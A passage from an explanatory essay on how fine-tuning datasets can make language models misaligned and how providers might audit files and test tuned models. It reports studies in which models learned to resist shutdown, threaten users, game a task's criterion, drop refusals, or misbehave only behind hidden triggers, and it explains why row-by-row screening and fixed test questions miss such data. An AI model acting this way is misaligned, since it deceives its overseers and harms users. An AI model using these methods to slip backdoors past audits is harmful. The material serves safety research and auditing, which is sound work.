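However, a provider could not simply reject all data above a certain dishonesty score, because the domains started from different baselines. Across all 20 datasets, the correlation between the dishonesty score and the misalignment the researchers later measured was only 0.05. For machiavellianism, meaning a readiness to manipulate people, it was 0.78. The rows do contain warning signs, but some are useful only when compared with other data on the same subject, much as a bank compares a restaurant's deposits with other restaurants' deposits.

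It is also uncertain how often a narrow flaw spreads. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The misalignment was more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67 with size), which is a reason for caution about the large closed models that some providers tune. The models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. When stopping early was not possible, a lower learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments to the weights at each step, removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

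Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data quickly reverses the damage, but this apparent recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the questions and on the model that judges the answers.

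These results make the size of the effect hard to predict, but they don't cast doubt on whether it exists. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. So the bad answers caused the change, rather than the subject or fine-tuning itself.

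### Persona selection

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose an explanation for why a model that learns to write insecure code would also recommend violence. Their explanation also covers the bird names. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during its original training on a vast amount of text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. The researchers predict that training on any further example will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

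On this account, each example is evidence about who is speaking. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious and less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant, and someone who uses outdated bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century.

A hypothetical calculation shows how such evidence builds up. Suppose the odds that the assistant is a nineteenth-century character start at one to a million, and that such a character is twice as likely as a modern one to give each bird name in the file. One name raises the odds to two to a million, too small a change to notice. Twenty names multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes them roughly even. Training does not literally follow this rule, but the example shows why a reviewer can correctly judge every row harmless and still fail to see that the file as a whole is harmful.

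The explanation also fits the finding that a model does not become broadly misaligned when it is trained on the same insecure code but with prompts that openly ask for it. The code is no longer evidence of malice, because the character is only doing what the user asked. Researchers call rewording the prompts in this way inoculation prompting. A screener therefore cannot tell from the response alone whether a row is dangerous. A company that wants a model to produce flawed programs for a security course may have much the same code in its file as a saboteur.

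Some evidence for persona selection comes from inside models. Marks and colleagues cite research that found internal features for traits such as secrecy and sarcasm. These features are active when a model reads text in which people show those traits, and artificially strengthening them makes the assistant show the traits too. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Domingues and colleagues note that other researchers explain emergent misalignment by the intent or context that the data imply, or by properties of the training process, and that nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other on the same data and models.

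### Lists of numbers and log-linearity

Persona selection is less helpful when no human reader could tell what a row implies about its author. In experiments on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write lists of random-looking numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model, the student, on the lists. The student became much more likely to answer "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

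The rows here contain only numbers, and a reviewer would have no reason to reject 482, 971, 675.

Aden-Ali and colleagues have a mathematical explanation, which they call log-linearity. It starts from the system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the conversation. Let *s* be the instruction "You really love owls", *p* a request for numbers and *r* the list that the model gives in response. The quantity

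*c* = log Pr(*r* | *p*, *s*) − log Pr(*r* | *p*)

is positive if the instruction makes that particular list more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. For most lists *c* is tiny, since owls have almost nothing to do with numbers. But the teacher wrote its lists under the instruction, so on average they are slightly more likely with it than without it.

Suppose *c* is 0.01 for each row, so that the instruction makes each list about 1% more likely. That effect is too small to detect in a single row, but over 10,000 rows the values add up to 100. If their signs were random, as they might be in an ordinary file, the values would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be around 1 in size.

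To explain why the sum matters, Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that a model's probabilities have a simple structure:

log Pr(*r* | *p*, *s*) ≈ ⟨ψ(*p*, *r*), φ(*s*)⟩

Here φ turns the instruction into a vector (a list of numbers), ψ does the same for the prompt and response, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. Vectors with about 10,000 entries are enough to capture much of the behaviour of real models.

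Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, work out what follows for fine-tuning. With no instruction present, lowering the loss on the file means increasing

Σᵢ log Pr(*r*ᵢ | *p*ᵢ) ≈ ⟨φ(∅), Σᵢ ψ(*p*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)⟩

where φ(∅) stands for the model's default state. The rows enter this formula only through their sum. Training therefore pushes the default state in the direction of the sum, and if that direction lies close to the one in which the owl instruction would have pushed it, the model starts to behave as if it had received the instruction. Syla and Li stress that no secret message passes between the models. The data strengthen tendencies that the student already had.

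This argument assumes that fine-tuning changes φ(∅) but leaves ψ almost unchanged, and that ψ is similar in different models. If so, the effects should transfer between models. They do with preference data, where each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on preference pairs with no apparent connection to sycophancy or misalignment can increase either trait, compared with training on randomly chosen pairs, even when the student and teacher are different models. But with the number lists, subliminal learning works only when the student and teacher start from the same base model. The assumption that ψ is similar across models therefore seems to hold for only some kinds of data.

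The restriction to a shared base model is somewhat reassuring for a provider. Many honest customers train a small model on the output of a larger one. If the larger model comes from another company, hidden traits should be less likely to carry over.

### Behaviour behind a trigger

Clarke and colleagues found that mixing in harmless rows can strengthen the effect, which could not happen if the effects of individual rows simply added up.

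In one of their experiments, the teacher was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, instructed to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user who introduced himself as Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then trained a new student on the same lists plus 100,000 that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. This student answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none that didn't. The name had become a trigger, a cue that must be present for the trained behaviour to appear.

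Extra training does not explain the result. A student that trained on the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps still gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists, and no others, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. However, a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, did learn to answer in German from a very large set of Michael's lists alone in one run. When the researchers removed the name from the lists, the effect disappeared.

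The table shows how often students displayed a trait on prompts with the trigger, before and after the researchers added contrasting examples that had neither the trigger nor the trait:

| Trait | Model | Without contrasting examples | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German | Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| Nineteenth-century persona | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
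| Nineteenth-century persona | Gemma-3-4b-it | 10.0% or less | 77.3% |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |

In the persona experiment, outdated bird names went to Michael and current names went to James and Alice. No teacher model wrote these rows, so the effect does not depend on subliminal learning.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the strength of the trait on a prompt is 3*a* if the prompt asks for a list of numbers, plus *b* if it mentions Michael. The 3 reflects that the task takes up more of the prompt than the name does. Michael's lists involve both and have the trait at strength 1, so training has to reach 3*a* + *b* = 1. Many values of *a* and *b* satisfy this, but if training favours small weights, meaning the smallest *a*² + *b*², it arrives at *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. When Michael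 later asks for a short story, only *b* counts, so the trait has a strength of 0.1.

The other users' lists involve the same task without the trait, so fitting them requires 3*a* = 0. That leaves *b* = 1, and Michael now gets his story in German. The added rows contain no German, but they teach the model that the language doesn't depend on the task.

This resembles the magazine replies, where removing rows linked a tone to a topic, except that here adding rows links a trait to a name. In both cases, a judgment about one part of a file may not hold for the whole.

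German and old bird names are not harmful, and a reviewer would pass all of those rows. The experiment on misaligned answers did produce a harmful result, but some of its rows had visible flaws. They showed a model gaming the criterion for a task, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. The misalignment appeared under that prompt, while under an ordinary one the rate stayed about where it was before training. The clearest case of harmless rows producing a harmful model is another experiment, in which Clarke and colleagues got the same kind of result with number lists from a misaligned teacher. Every row was a list of numbers, and the model trained on them picked up the teacher's misalignment.

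Attempts to make a model safer can also create triggers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three methods developers use to reduce emergent misalignment. All three lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but some of the remaining misalignment then appeared only when the prompt contained certain cues, including benign ones.

### Ordinary data and lost refusals

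Fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can make it refuse dangerous requests less reliably. Domingues and colleagues treat this as related to emergent misalignment but distinct, because the model need not become malicious, only more willing to do what users ask. They cite several studies in which this happened after training on small amounts of data, some of it benign, and even with LoRA.

One reason may be that a file for customer support or translation consists entirely of helpful answers. Training on a thousand examples of compliance pushes the model towards compliance, and the file contains no refusals to counter this. A reviewer would have no grounds to object to any row, and in this case even the file as a whole might look as it should.

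The loss is not inevitable, though. The control models that Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour in tests that included requests for dangerous content. Those models were trained for only one pass over the data at a low learning rate, so customers who train for longer may see a different result.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the term "side-effect misalignment" for changes of this kind, meaning any change in alignment-relevant behaviour that is not part of the explicit objective in the training data. By this definition, nobody can find the change by reading the data for what the examples are meant to teach. It can be observed only by comparing the model's behaviour before and after training.

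### Effect and intent

All of these effects can arise unintentionally. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to hostile AI agents. The *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, reports that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and that Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.8.

Removing it also hurt performance. In a simulation in which models run a retail business, Opus 4.8 did not show its predecessor's misbehaviour, but it was less successful, falling for scams more easily and negotiating worse deals. Persona selection may explain this, since a character who drives a hard bargain may also be one who bluffs. If so, the useful skill and the side effect may come from the same examples, and a provider that tells a customer to remove the harmful rows may be asking for the impossible.

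Anthropic mentions the case in connection with training environments, so the cause may not have been a file of prompts and responses like those customers upload. But Anthropic had full access to the training and the model, and it evidently did not foresee the result. A customer who uploads a few hundred examples to someone else's service is much less likely to foresee such a result.

Unlike structuring, which the law defines by its purpose, harmful fine-tuning can happen without intent. Two customers who upload identical files get equally harmful models, even if one is a saboteur and the other is a clinic whose staff wrote careless answers. The provider has the same reason to withhold both models, but intent matters for what it does next, since the clinic needs help repairing its data and the saboteur should probably lose access to the service.

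A customer may also upload a file intended to corrupt a model and fail, as could easily happen with the 10 models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that did not become consistently misaligned. A provider that looks only at effects on the model would approve the job, and the customer could try again with another file.

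## Auditing the whole dataset before training

Screening examples one at a time often flags nothing in a harmful dataset. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), which tests language models that investigate fine-tuning jobs, reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged no examples in most of the paper's harmful datasets. An audit of the whole dataset may still find evidence of harm, because weak signs in individual examples can add up.

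### Adding up weak signs

Suppose an auditor can score every example for some trait, such as dishonesty. Scores in harmless files average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. In one harmful file, every example's score is shifted 0.1 towards the trait. Nobody could spot this from single examples, since about 46% of those in the harmful file still score below the harmless average.

If the auditor adds up *n* scores, the lean contributes 0.1*n* to the total, while the random variation grows only with the square root of *n*. The standard score of the whole file is therefore, on average,

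*z* = 0.1*n* / √*n* = 0.1√*n*

which is 0.3 for 10 examples, 1 for 100 and about 3.2 for 1,000. Fewer than one harmless file in a thousand would score as high as 3.2 by chance.

That is strong evidence if the auditor had dishonesty in mind from the start. But an auditor who tests the file for 10,000 possible traits should expect about eight of them to reach 3.2 in a perfectly harmless file. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a harmless file at 5%, the auditor has to share the 5% among all 10,000 tests, which raises the bar from about 1.6 to about 4.4. The harmful file reaches the higher bar, on average, when

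*n* = (4.417 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,950

At that size the audit has only an even chance of catching the file, because the file's score is as likely to fall below the average as above it. A 90% chance takes about 3,250 examples. An auditor testing for a single trait would need about 270 examples for an even chance, so searching 10,000 traits takes only about seven times as much data.

All this assumes that the examples are independent, meaning that the random part of one score reveals nothing about the random part of another. Real files often break this assumption, because one person wrote all the examples or one template produced them. If the scores of any two examples have a correlation of just 0.01, the formula becomes

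*z* = 0.1√*n* / √(1 + 0.01(*n* − 1))

and 1,000 examples give a score of 0.95 instead of 3.2. However large the file, the score never rises above 1. More data can't solve this problem. The auditor would need a better comparison, such as other files that people produced in the same way.

The auditor also has to know what score is normal for the dataset's subject. In the experiments with false facts, each of the four domains had its own baseline for dishonesty. If the auditor sets the baseline for medical data 0.1 too low, every large medical file will look suspicious.

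### Forecasting from a reading of the file

One way to get a score is to have a language model read the file. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark to test how well this works. Each of its more than 5,000 questions combines a model, a dataset and one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, sycophancy or resisting shutdown. The forecaster must give the probability that the misbehaviour will emerge when the model is fine-tuned on the dataset.

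Ten of the 32 datasets each contain answers with one flaw in one field, such as overconfident financial forecasts or deliberately shallow help with coding. Six contain verified answers to questions about subjects like astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two public collections of ordinary training data, Dolci and UltraChat. In most of these 16, flawed examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the file.

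A provider with a new model would have results only from older ones. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues fitted their forecaster to 2,336 cases from the 12 weaker models and tested it on 426 cases that combined the five strongest models with unfamiliar datasets. The forecaster uses four signals, all of them available before training:

1. The base rate, α, is how often this misbehaviour emerged in the earlier fine-tuning runs.
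2. Coherence, γ, comes from reading the data. An agent based on GPT-5 searches the 1,000 rows, reads some 100 to 200 of them and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. A language model then scores how consistently these patterns push towards the misbehaviour in question, and the forecaster uses the average of five such scores.
3. Breadth, *B*, is the file's highest coherence score for any of the 16 misbehaviours.
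4. Susceptibility, *b*, is how often the model picks the misaligned answers to the 200 test questions before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁α + *w*₂γ + *w*₃*B* + *w*₄*b*))

The weights *w* are chosen to best fit the earlier cases. The regression relies almost entirely on *B*, which has a correlation of 0.79 with the number of misbehaviours that emerge. This is expected given emergent misalignment, and it means that a forecaster of deception should also look for signs of sycophancy.

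The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801. On a version of the test where the misbehaviour emerged in exactly half the cases, it was right 69.7% of the time.

Asking a frontier model directly worked much worse. The 17 models that Chen and colleagues tried had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65 after seeing 100 examples from the file. When the researchers gave one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same four signals, it ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, was 0.206, against 0.134 for the regression. Forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17. So the ranking seems to depend mainly on investigating the file and splitting up the question, while the regression makes the probabilities trustworthy. A provider needs both to set a threshold for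 rejecting jobs.

Large providers are well placed to fit such a regression because they have trained many customers' models. They would need to keep the signals and test results from past jobs, but not the customers' files. Microsoft keeps only a verdict from its safety evaluation, so it would have to start storing more data.

The result comes from files of 1,000 examples and from multiple-choice tests, and a careful reader could find flaws in most of the harmful files. A forecaster of this kind would probably find little useful information in the number lists used in subliminal learning.

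### Side effects that readers fail to predict

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test of auditing by reading. Researchers at the AI research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, released 6,575 datasets chosen for side effects that a reader would not expect. Each has about 150 prompts and responses and makes a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, more likely to show one of eight target behaviours, which include resisting shutdown, threatening the user and talking as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of answers to everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism by apologising repeatedly.

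In a study of 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers tried to pick the behaviour from the list of eight. They saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. The results cover the 21 participants who passed an attention check, and they depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer:

| | Any behaviour the dataset induces | Target behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
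| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |

Under the stricter scoring, one answer in eight is correct, so guessing gives 12.5%. Ye and colleagues planned to use this scoring, but after the study they found that many datasets induce several of the behaviours. If a dataset designed to induce distress also makes the model resist shutdown, a participant who predicted that resistance made a good forecast. The researchers therefore accepted any behaviour that the dataset induces. On average, about four of the eight answers then count as correct, so guessing gives 50%.

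The looser scoring is fairer, but it rewards repeating a common answer. Resistance to shutdown increased with 67% of the datasets in the study, so someone who always gave that answer would have been correct for about two-thirds of them, more often than the researchers were. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it missed the target. The stricter scores are therefore better evidence that the model found something specific in the data. On those, it scored 57%, more than four times what guessing would give, while the researchers scored 21%, less than twice the guessing rate.

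GPT-5.6 Sol did well in the Transluce study, where every dataset had a side effect and the model only had to identify it. The forecasting benchmark instead required it to predict whether a given misbehaviour would emerge at all, which is the question a provider faces with every upload. Prompted directly, it scored only 48.8% on the balanced version of that benchmark, slightly below chance. Because the Transluce collection has no harmless files, it can't be used to measure how many honest customers a model used this way would wrongly flag.

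Even when given the list of behaviours, three versions of GPT-5.6 all missed the target for 20% of the datasets in the full collection. Another frontier model, given four guesses but no list, made no guess close to the target for 19%. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the models may have named a different behaviour that the dataset does induce.

### Why unpredictable side effects transfer less

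A provider would like to know whether a side effect comes from the dataset or is specific to one model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more models on every dataset, two from the Llama family and three larger Qwen models. The side effect appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets, and in the largest, Qwen3-14B, for 82%. The share of datasets that produced it in all five was 85% for the nineteenth-century persona but only 55% for bad advice about drunk driving.

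Side effects that were harder to predict transferred less often. When the GPT-5.6 auditors correctly identified the behaviour, 84% of the datasets affected all five models, compared with 53% when none of the auditors identified it.

A plausible reason is that a reader and a model both respond to the meaning of the text. If the examples suggest a certain kind of character, a language model reading them can infer what the character will do, and other models trained on them will pick up the same character. An effect that no reader can infer may depend more on quirks of Qwen3-1.7B, much as number lists pass on a trait only between models with the same base. The difference could also be partly statistical, because many of the effects are small and some disappeared when the researchers retrained the same model on the same data. If the unpredictable effects are weaker on average, more of them will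 fail to show up in any new model.

Both explanations are mildly encouraging for providers, because the side effects that an audit is most likely to miss are also less likely to work on a model that the file's author has not tested. However, about half of them did transfer to all five models, and these models are all much smaller than those that OpenAI or Google tunes for customers.

### Persona vectors

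Before training, a provider can also run the file through the model without changing its weights and record the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The activations may show a trait that no reader would notice.

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait. A common way to find such a direction is to collect responses that show the trait and neutral responses to the same prompts, average the activations for each set and subtract:

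**v** = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made vectors this way for traits such as overconfidence and formality. They could use each vector to detect its trait, or to strengthen the trait by adding the vector to the model's activations as it generated text.

To screen a training example with prompt *x* and response *y*, the provider lets the model write its own response *y*′ to the same prompt and calculates the projection difference

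score = **v** · [**a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y*′)]

where **a** stands for the activations. Take an invented case with only two activations, in which **v** is (0.6, 0.8). If the customer's response gives (3, 2) and the model's own gives (2, 2), the difference is (1, 0) and the score is 0.6. The customer's response lies further towards the trait than what the model would have written anyway, so training on it should push the model that way. The average over all examples gives a score for the file, and the pooling calculation applies to it.

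Comparing the dataset's answers with the model's own serves the same purpose as a bank comparing a customer's activity with their past activity. A medical dataset might score high for some trait just because it is about medicine, but the model's own answers to the same questions are also about medicine, so the comparison removes much of that effect.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared the projection difference with a faster method and a slower one. The faster one, Vector Filter, leaves out the model's own responses. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, against 142 for the projection difference, but it can give high scores to examples that would teach the model nothing new. The slower one, Concept Influence, estimates how the trait would change if an example counted slightly more in training. It took 1,170 seconds, not including a compute-intensive preparatory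 step.

The researchers mixed equal parts harmless and flawed examples, removed those with the highest scores and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the rest. The two methods that need less computation did well when the flawed data were close to the subjects of the test, as with bad medical advice. They were much less reliable for incorrectly solved mathematics problems, where Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. This is a serious weakness because providers most need help with data whose subject gives no hint of the harm. Concept Influence worked better on such data, but it requires a model that has already been through the training.

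Many customers fine-tune a model that someone has already tuned, so it matters whether a persona vector still works after further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, still steered the finished one. If this also holds for customers' models, a provider could build its vectors once per base model instead of once per job.

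### Predicting behaviour from averaged activations

A persona vector starts with a trait and measures how far the data lean towards it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, start with the data. Their method has three steps:

1. Run each of the *n* examples through the untrained model, record the activations **h**ᵢ at the last token and average them: **h** = (**h**₁ + … + **h**ₙ) / *n*.
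2. Add α**h** to the model's activations while it answers test questions, where α is a number that sets the strength.
3. Count how often the answers show the behaviour.

The average is a crude proxy for training. Averaging mostly cancels out the differences between examples and leaves what they have in common in **h**.

The researchers tried this on subliminal-learning datasets with a hidden preference for pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each as its favourite:

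| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are close. The method gets the direction right for Reagan but badly underestimates the size of the effect. It predicts a rise for New York, but the preference almost disappeared. Ordinary training data had the same effect, and Wang and colleagues cannot explain why.

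They also predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on harmless instructions that never mention safety. The method predicted a rate of 52.1%, and the measured rate rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. No single row in the file caused the increase, just as no single row causes the loss of refusals that can follow ordinary fine-tuning.

For Qwen3-14B, the prediction took about 18% as much computing time as training on the panda data and about 27% as much as training on the New York data. The method needs the model's activations, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models, but the company that runs the model has them.

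The choice of α is a bigger obstacle. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a provider that has not yet trained the model doesn't know which result is best. For the harmless instructions, raising α from 2 to 3 lowers the predicted rate of unsafe answers from 52.1% to 1.1%, because the model stops writing coherent text.

The test files were also unusually pure. Four examples from the Reagan dataset were enough to predict a rise, but every example there carried the preference. If only one example in ten leans towards a trait, the average lean is a tenth as large, and by the pooling calculation the auditor needs a hundred times as many examples to detect it. Wang and colleagues leave such mixtures to later work.

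### Searching without naming a behaviour

Most of the methods so far require the auditor to say what to look for. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone of refusal. The researchers' method works on preference data, where each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response.

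The software first groups features that tend to be active together, and then groups examples whose responses are about similar things. For every pairing of a feature group with a group of examples, it measures how much more often the features appear in chosen responses than in rejected ones. It then subtracts the same measure for the rest of the dataset:

Δ = (average inside the group) − (average outside it)

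The subtraction matters because chosen responses might be longer throughout the dataset and so contain more of almost everything. Searching so many pairings will also turn up some by chance, so the researchers split the data in half and keep only the pairings that have the same direction in both halves.

They tested the method by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's preference data. The predicted changes in features accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes they later measured (R² = 0.9). A related analysis, which looks for changes on particular kinds of prompt, reached 58%. This analysis is harder because the kinds of prompt it finds often make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to noticeably affect the model.

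The search found that part of Dolci, a widely used public dataset, rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did become less safe after training on it. The search did not require anyone to suspect the problem in advance, and Dolci was not created as sabotage.

What each method needs before it can start differs a good deal:

| Method | Behaviour to name in advance | Other requirements |
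|---|---|---|
| Forecasting (Chen and colleagues) | One of 16 misbehaviours | Results of earlier fine-tuning runs; the model's answers to test questions |
| Asking a language model (Ye and colleagues) | None, or a list to choose from | Only the file |
| Persona vectors (Kowal and colleagues) | One trait per vector | Responses with and without the trait; activations |
| Averaged activations (Wang and colleagues) | Whatever the test questions measure | A value for α; activations |
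| Sparse autoencoder (Bhalla and colleagues) | None | Chosen and rejected responses; an autoencoder trained for the model |

Most customers upload a single response to each prompt, so the last method can't be used on their files without changes. A provider could perhaps treat the customer's response as the chosen one and the model's own response as the rejected one, as the projection difference in effect does.

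A provider that chooses in advance which traits to check for has an easier statistical task, but it will miss any harm it hasn't thought of. Chen and colleagues suggest that checking for many known misbehaviours might help, since a file that pushes strongly towards any of them may also cause unknown ones. They propose testing this by hiding some misbehaviours from the forecaster during training.

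### Removing rows or rejecting the file

When an audit finds a problem, the provider could reject the whole file or remove the rows responsible. Removing rows is kinder to honest customers and works in some cases. Chen and colleagues mixed 500 harmless rows with 250 of sycophantic business advice and 250 of deliberately weak coding help, then had a language model decide which rows to drop. The model was more accurate when it also saw the forecast and the reasons for it. Without them it often missed the weak coding help, perhaps because a shallow answer doesn't look suspicious unless the reader knows the file contains many like it.

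They then filtered 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations that had already passed content moderation. For all four models tried, training on the filtered data gave the smallest increase in misalignment on their multiple-choice tests, or tied for the smallest. But the results were mixed when they compared filtering with deleting the same number of rows at random.

The benefit was also unclear in more realistic tests with Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an AI agent holds long conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour. GPT-4.1's misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all of it, a difference within the margin of error. One possible reason is that the forecaster learned to judge whole datasets, but filtering requires judging individual rows. The forecaster also learned from multiple-choice results, which may not predict how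 a model behaves in conversation.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee give a reason to expect such disappointments. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and tried to remove behaviours such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with a language model, with probes similar to persona vectors and with methods that need more computation, then removed the top 10% and trained again. For nearly every behaviour, removing them worked no better than removing examples at random, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid". Most of the behaviours appeared even when they trained the model only on coding problems.

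The same methods did work when the researchers added the harmful data themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model flagged reduced this rate to zero, and removing those that a probe flagged reduced it to 2.7%. Removing a random half of the examples reduced it only to 13.9%.

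Rosser and Lee suspect that the stubborn behaviours belong to an assistant persona that the model acquired in earlier training, and that almost any chat data will bring it out. Their explanation is close to the persona selection account. If they are right, removing rows helps when a recognisable part of the file causes the harm, but when the harm comes from what the whole file implies about the assistant, the provider can only accept the file, reject it or ask for a different one.

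Refusal was the exception in their experiments, because they could change it by removing the right rows. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes a similar success. Preference training had made OLMo 2 7B comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers took the average difference in activations between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals, and ranked all 378,000 training examples by how closely they matched it. Removing the top 30,000 and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Many of these examples seemed to be mislabelled, with the harmful response marked as the better one, and swapping the labels instead reduced harmful answers by 78%. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $500 to have a language model read every example.

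Goodfire needed a model that had already learned the bad behaviour, so a provider could not use this method to decide whether to accept a file. After a model fails a behavioural check, however, the provider could use the method to show the customer which examples to fix. OpenAI and Microsoft currently say they name only the category of harm.

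## Testing the model after training

Unlike a bank, a fine-tuning provider can test the finished product before releasing it. Comparing the fine-tuned model's answers with the original's can reveal more than the fixed limits on bad answers that OpenAI and Microsoft describe. Suppose a provider gives both models the same 330 harmful requests, and the original complies with 10 while the fine-tuned model complies with 26. The fine-tuned model's rate of 8% might pass a fixed limit, but the increase from 3% is about 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

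The comparison can also be open-ended. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives both models the same prompts, lists possible differences between them in plain language and keeps those that pass a statistical test. It found unexpected changes in models that developers had altered in three ways, and it reported no differences where none existed.

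But a comparison may find a real difference and miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Two comparison methods missed this and instead reported that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but only a side effect of the training.

### Why fixed questions miss triggers

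HEx-PHI, a widely used test, consists of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as malware and physical harm. It works well for detecting that a model has become generally more willing to help with such things, but it misses a model that misbehaves only after a trigger, because none of the 330 requests contains the trigger. For example, the model that answered Michael in German would not have used German in a test that left out his name.

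Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to show certain behaviours only when given a three-digit code. A tester who knew this would need about 500 guesses on average to find the code. In practice, the tester wouldn't know whether the trigger was a number, a name or a way of phrasing a question.

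The customer's file makes a trigger much easier to find. A model usually learns a trigger from examples that contain it, so a tester can find it in the file, add it to the 330 requests and send them again. The same approach works if the model misbehaves only under a certain system prompt or when the user writes in a code. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, by Egler, Schulman and Carlini, describes a model that gives harmful answers to 4% of the plain requests and 57% of those with the trigger.

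### An agent that investigates the job

Egler and her co-authors built an auditing agent, a language model with tools that investigates a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score. They tested it on 13 models that they had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Eight were harmful:

- two that stop refusing under a particular system prompt
- two that exchange harmful messages in a code
- one trained on an ordinary file with a few harmful rows
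- one trained on insecure code
- one trained to write insecure code only after a trigger
- one trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher.

The other five were benign. Their training data were general instructions, helpful answers, questions about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code that the prompts requested for teaching.

Per-example screening can do badly, as it did on the file with a few harmful rows. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of those rows, but it flagged 10.75% of the ordinary dataset that the researchers made the file from, including a passage about the fear of death.

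The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with up to six tools:

1. view the training data, one row at a time
2. get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model, which reads it in chunks of 100 rows and copies out suspicious ones
3. put the same prompt to the original and the fine-tuned model
4. run HEx-PHI
5. run HEx-PHI in a form adapted to the job, for instance with a cue from the file
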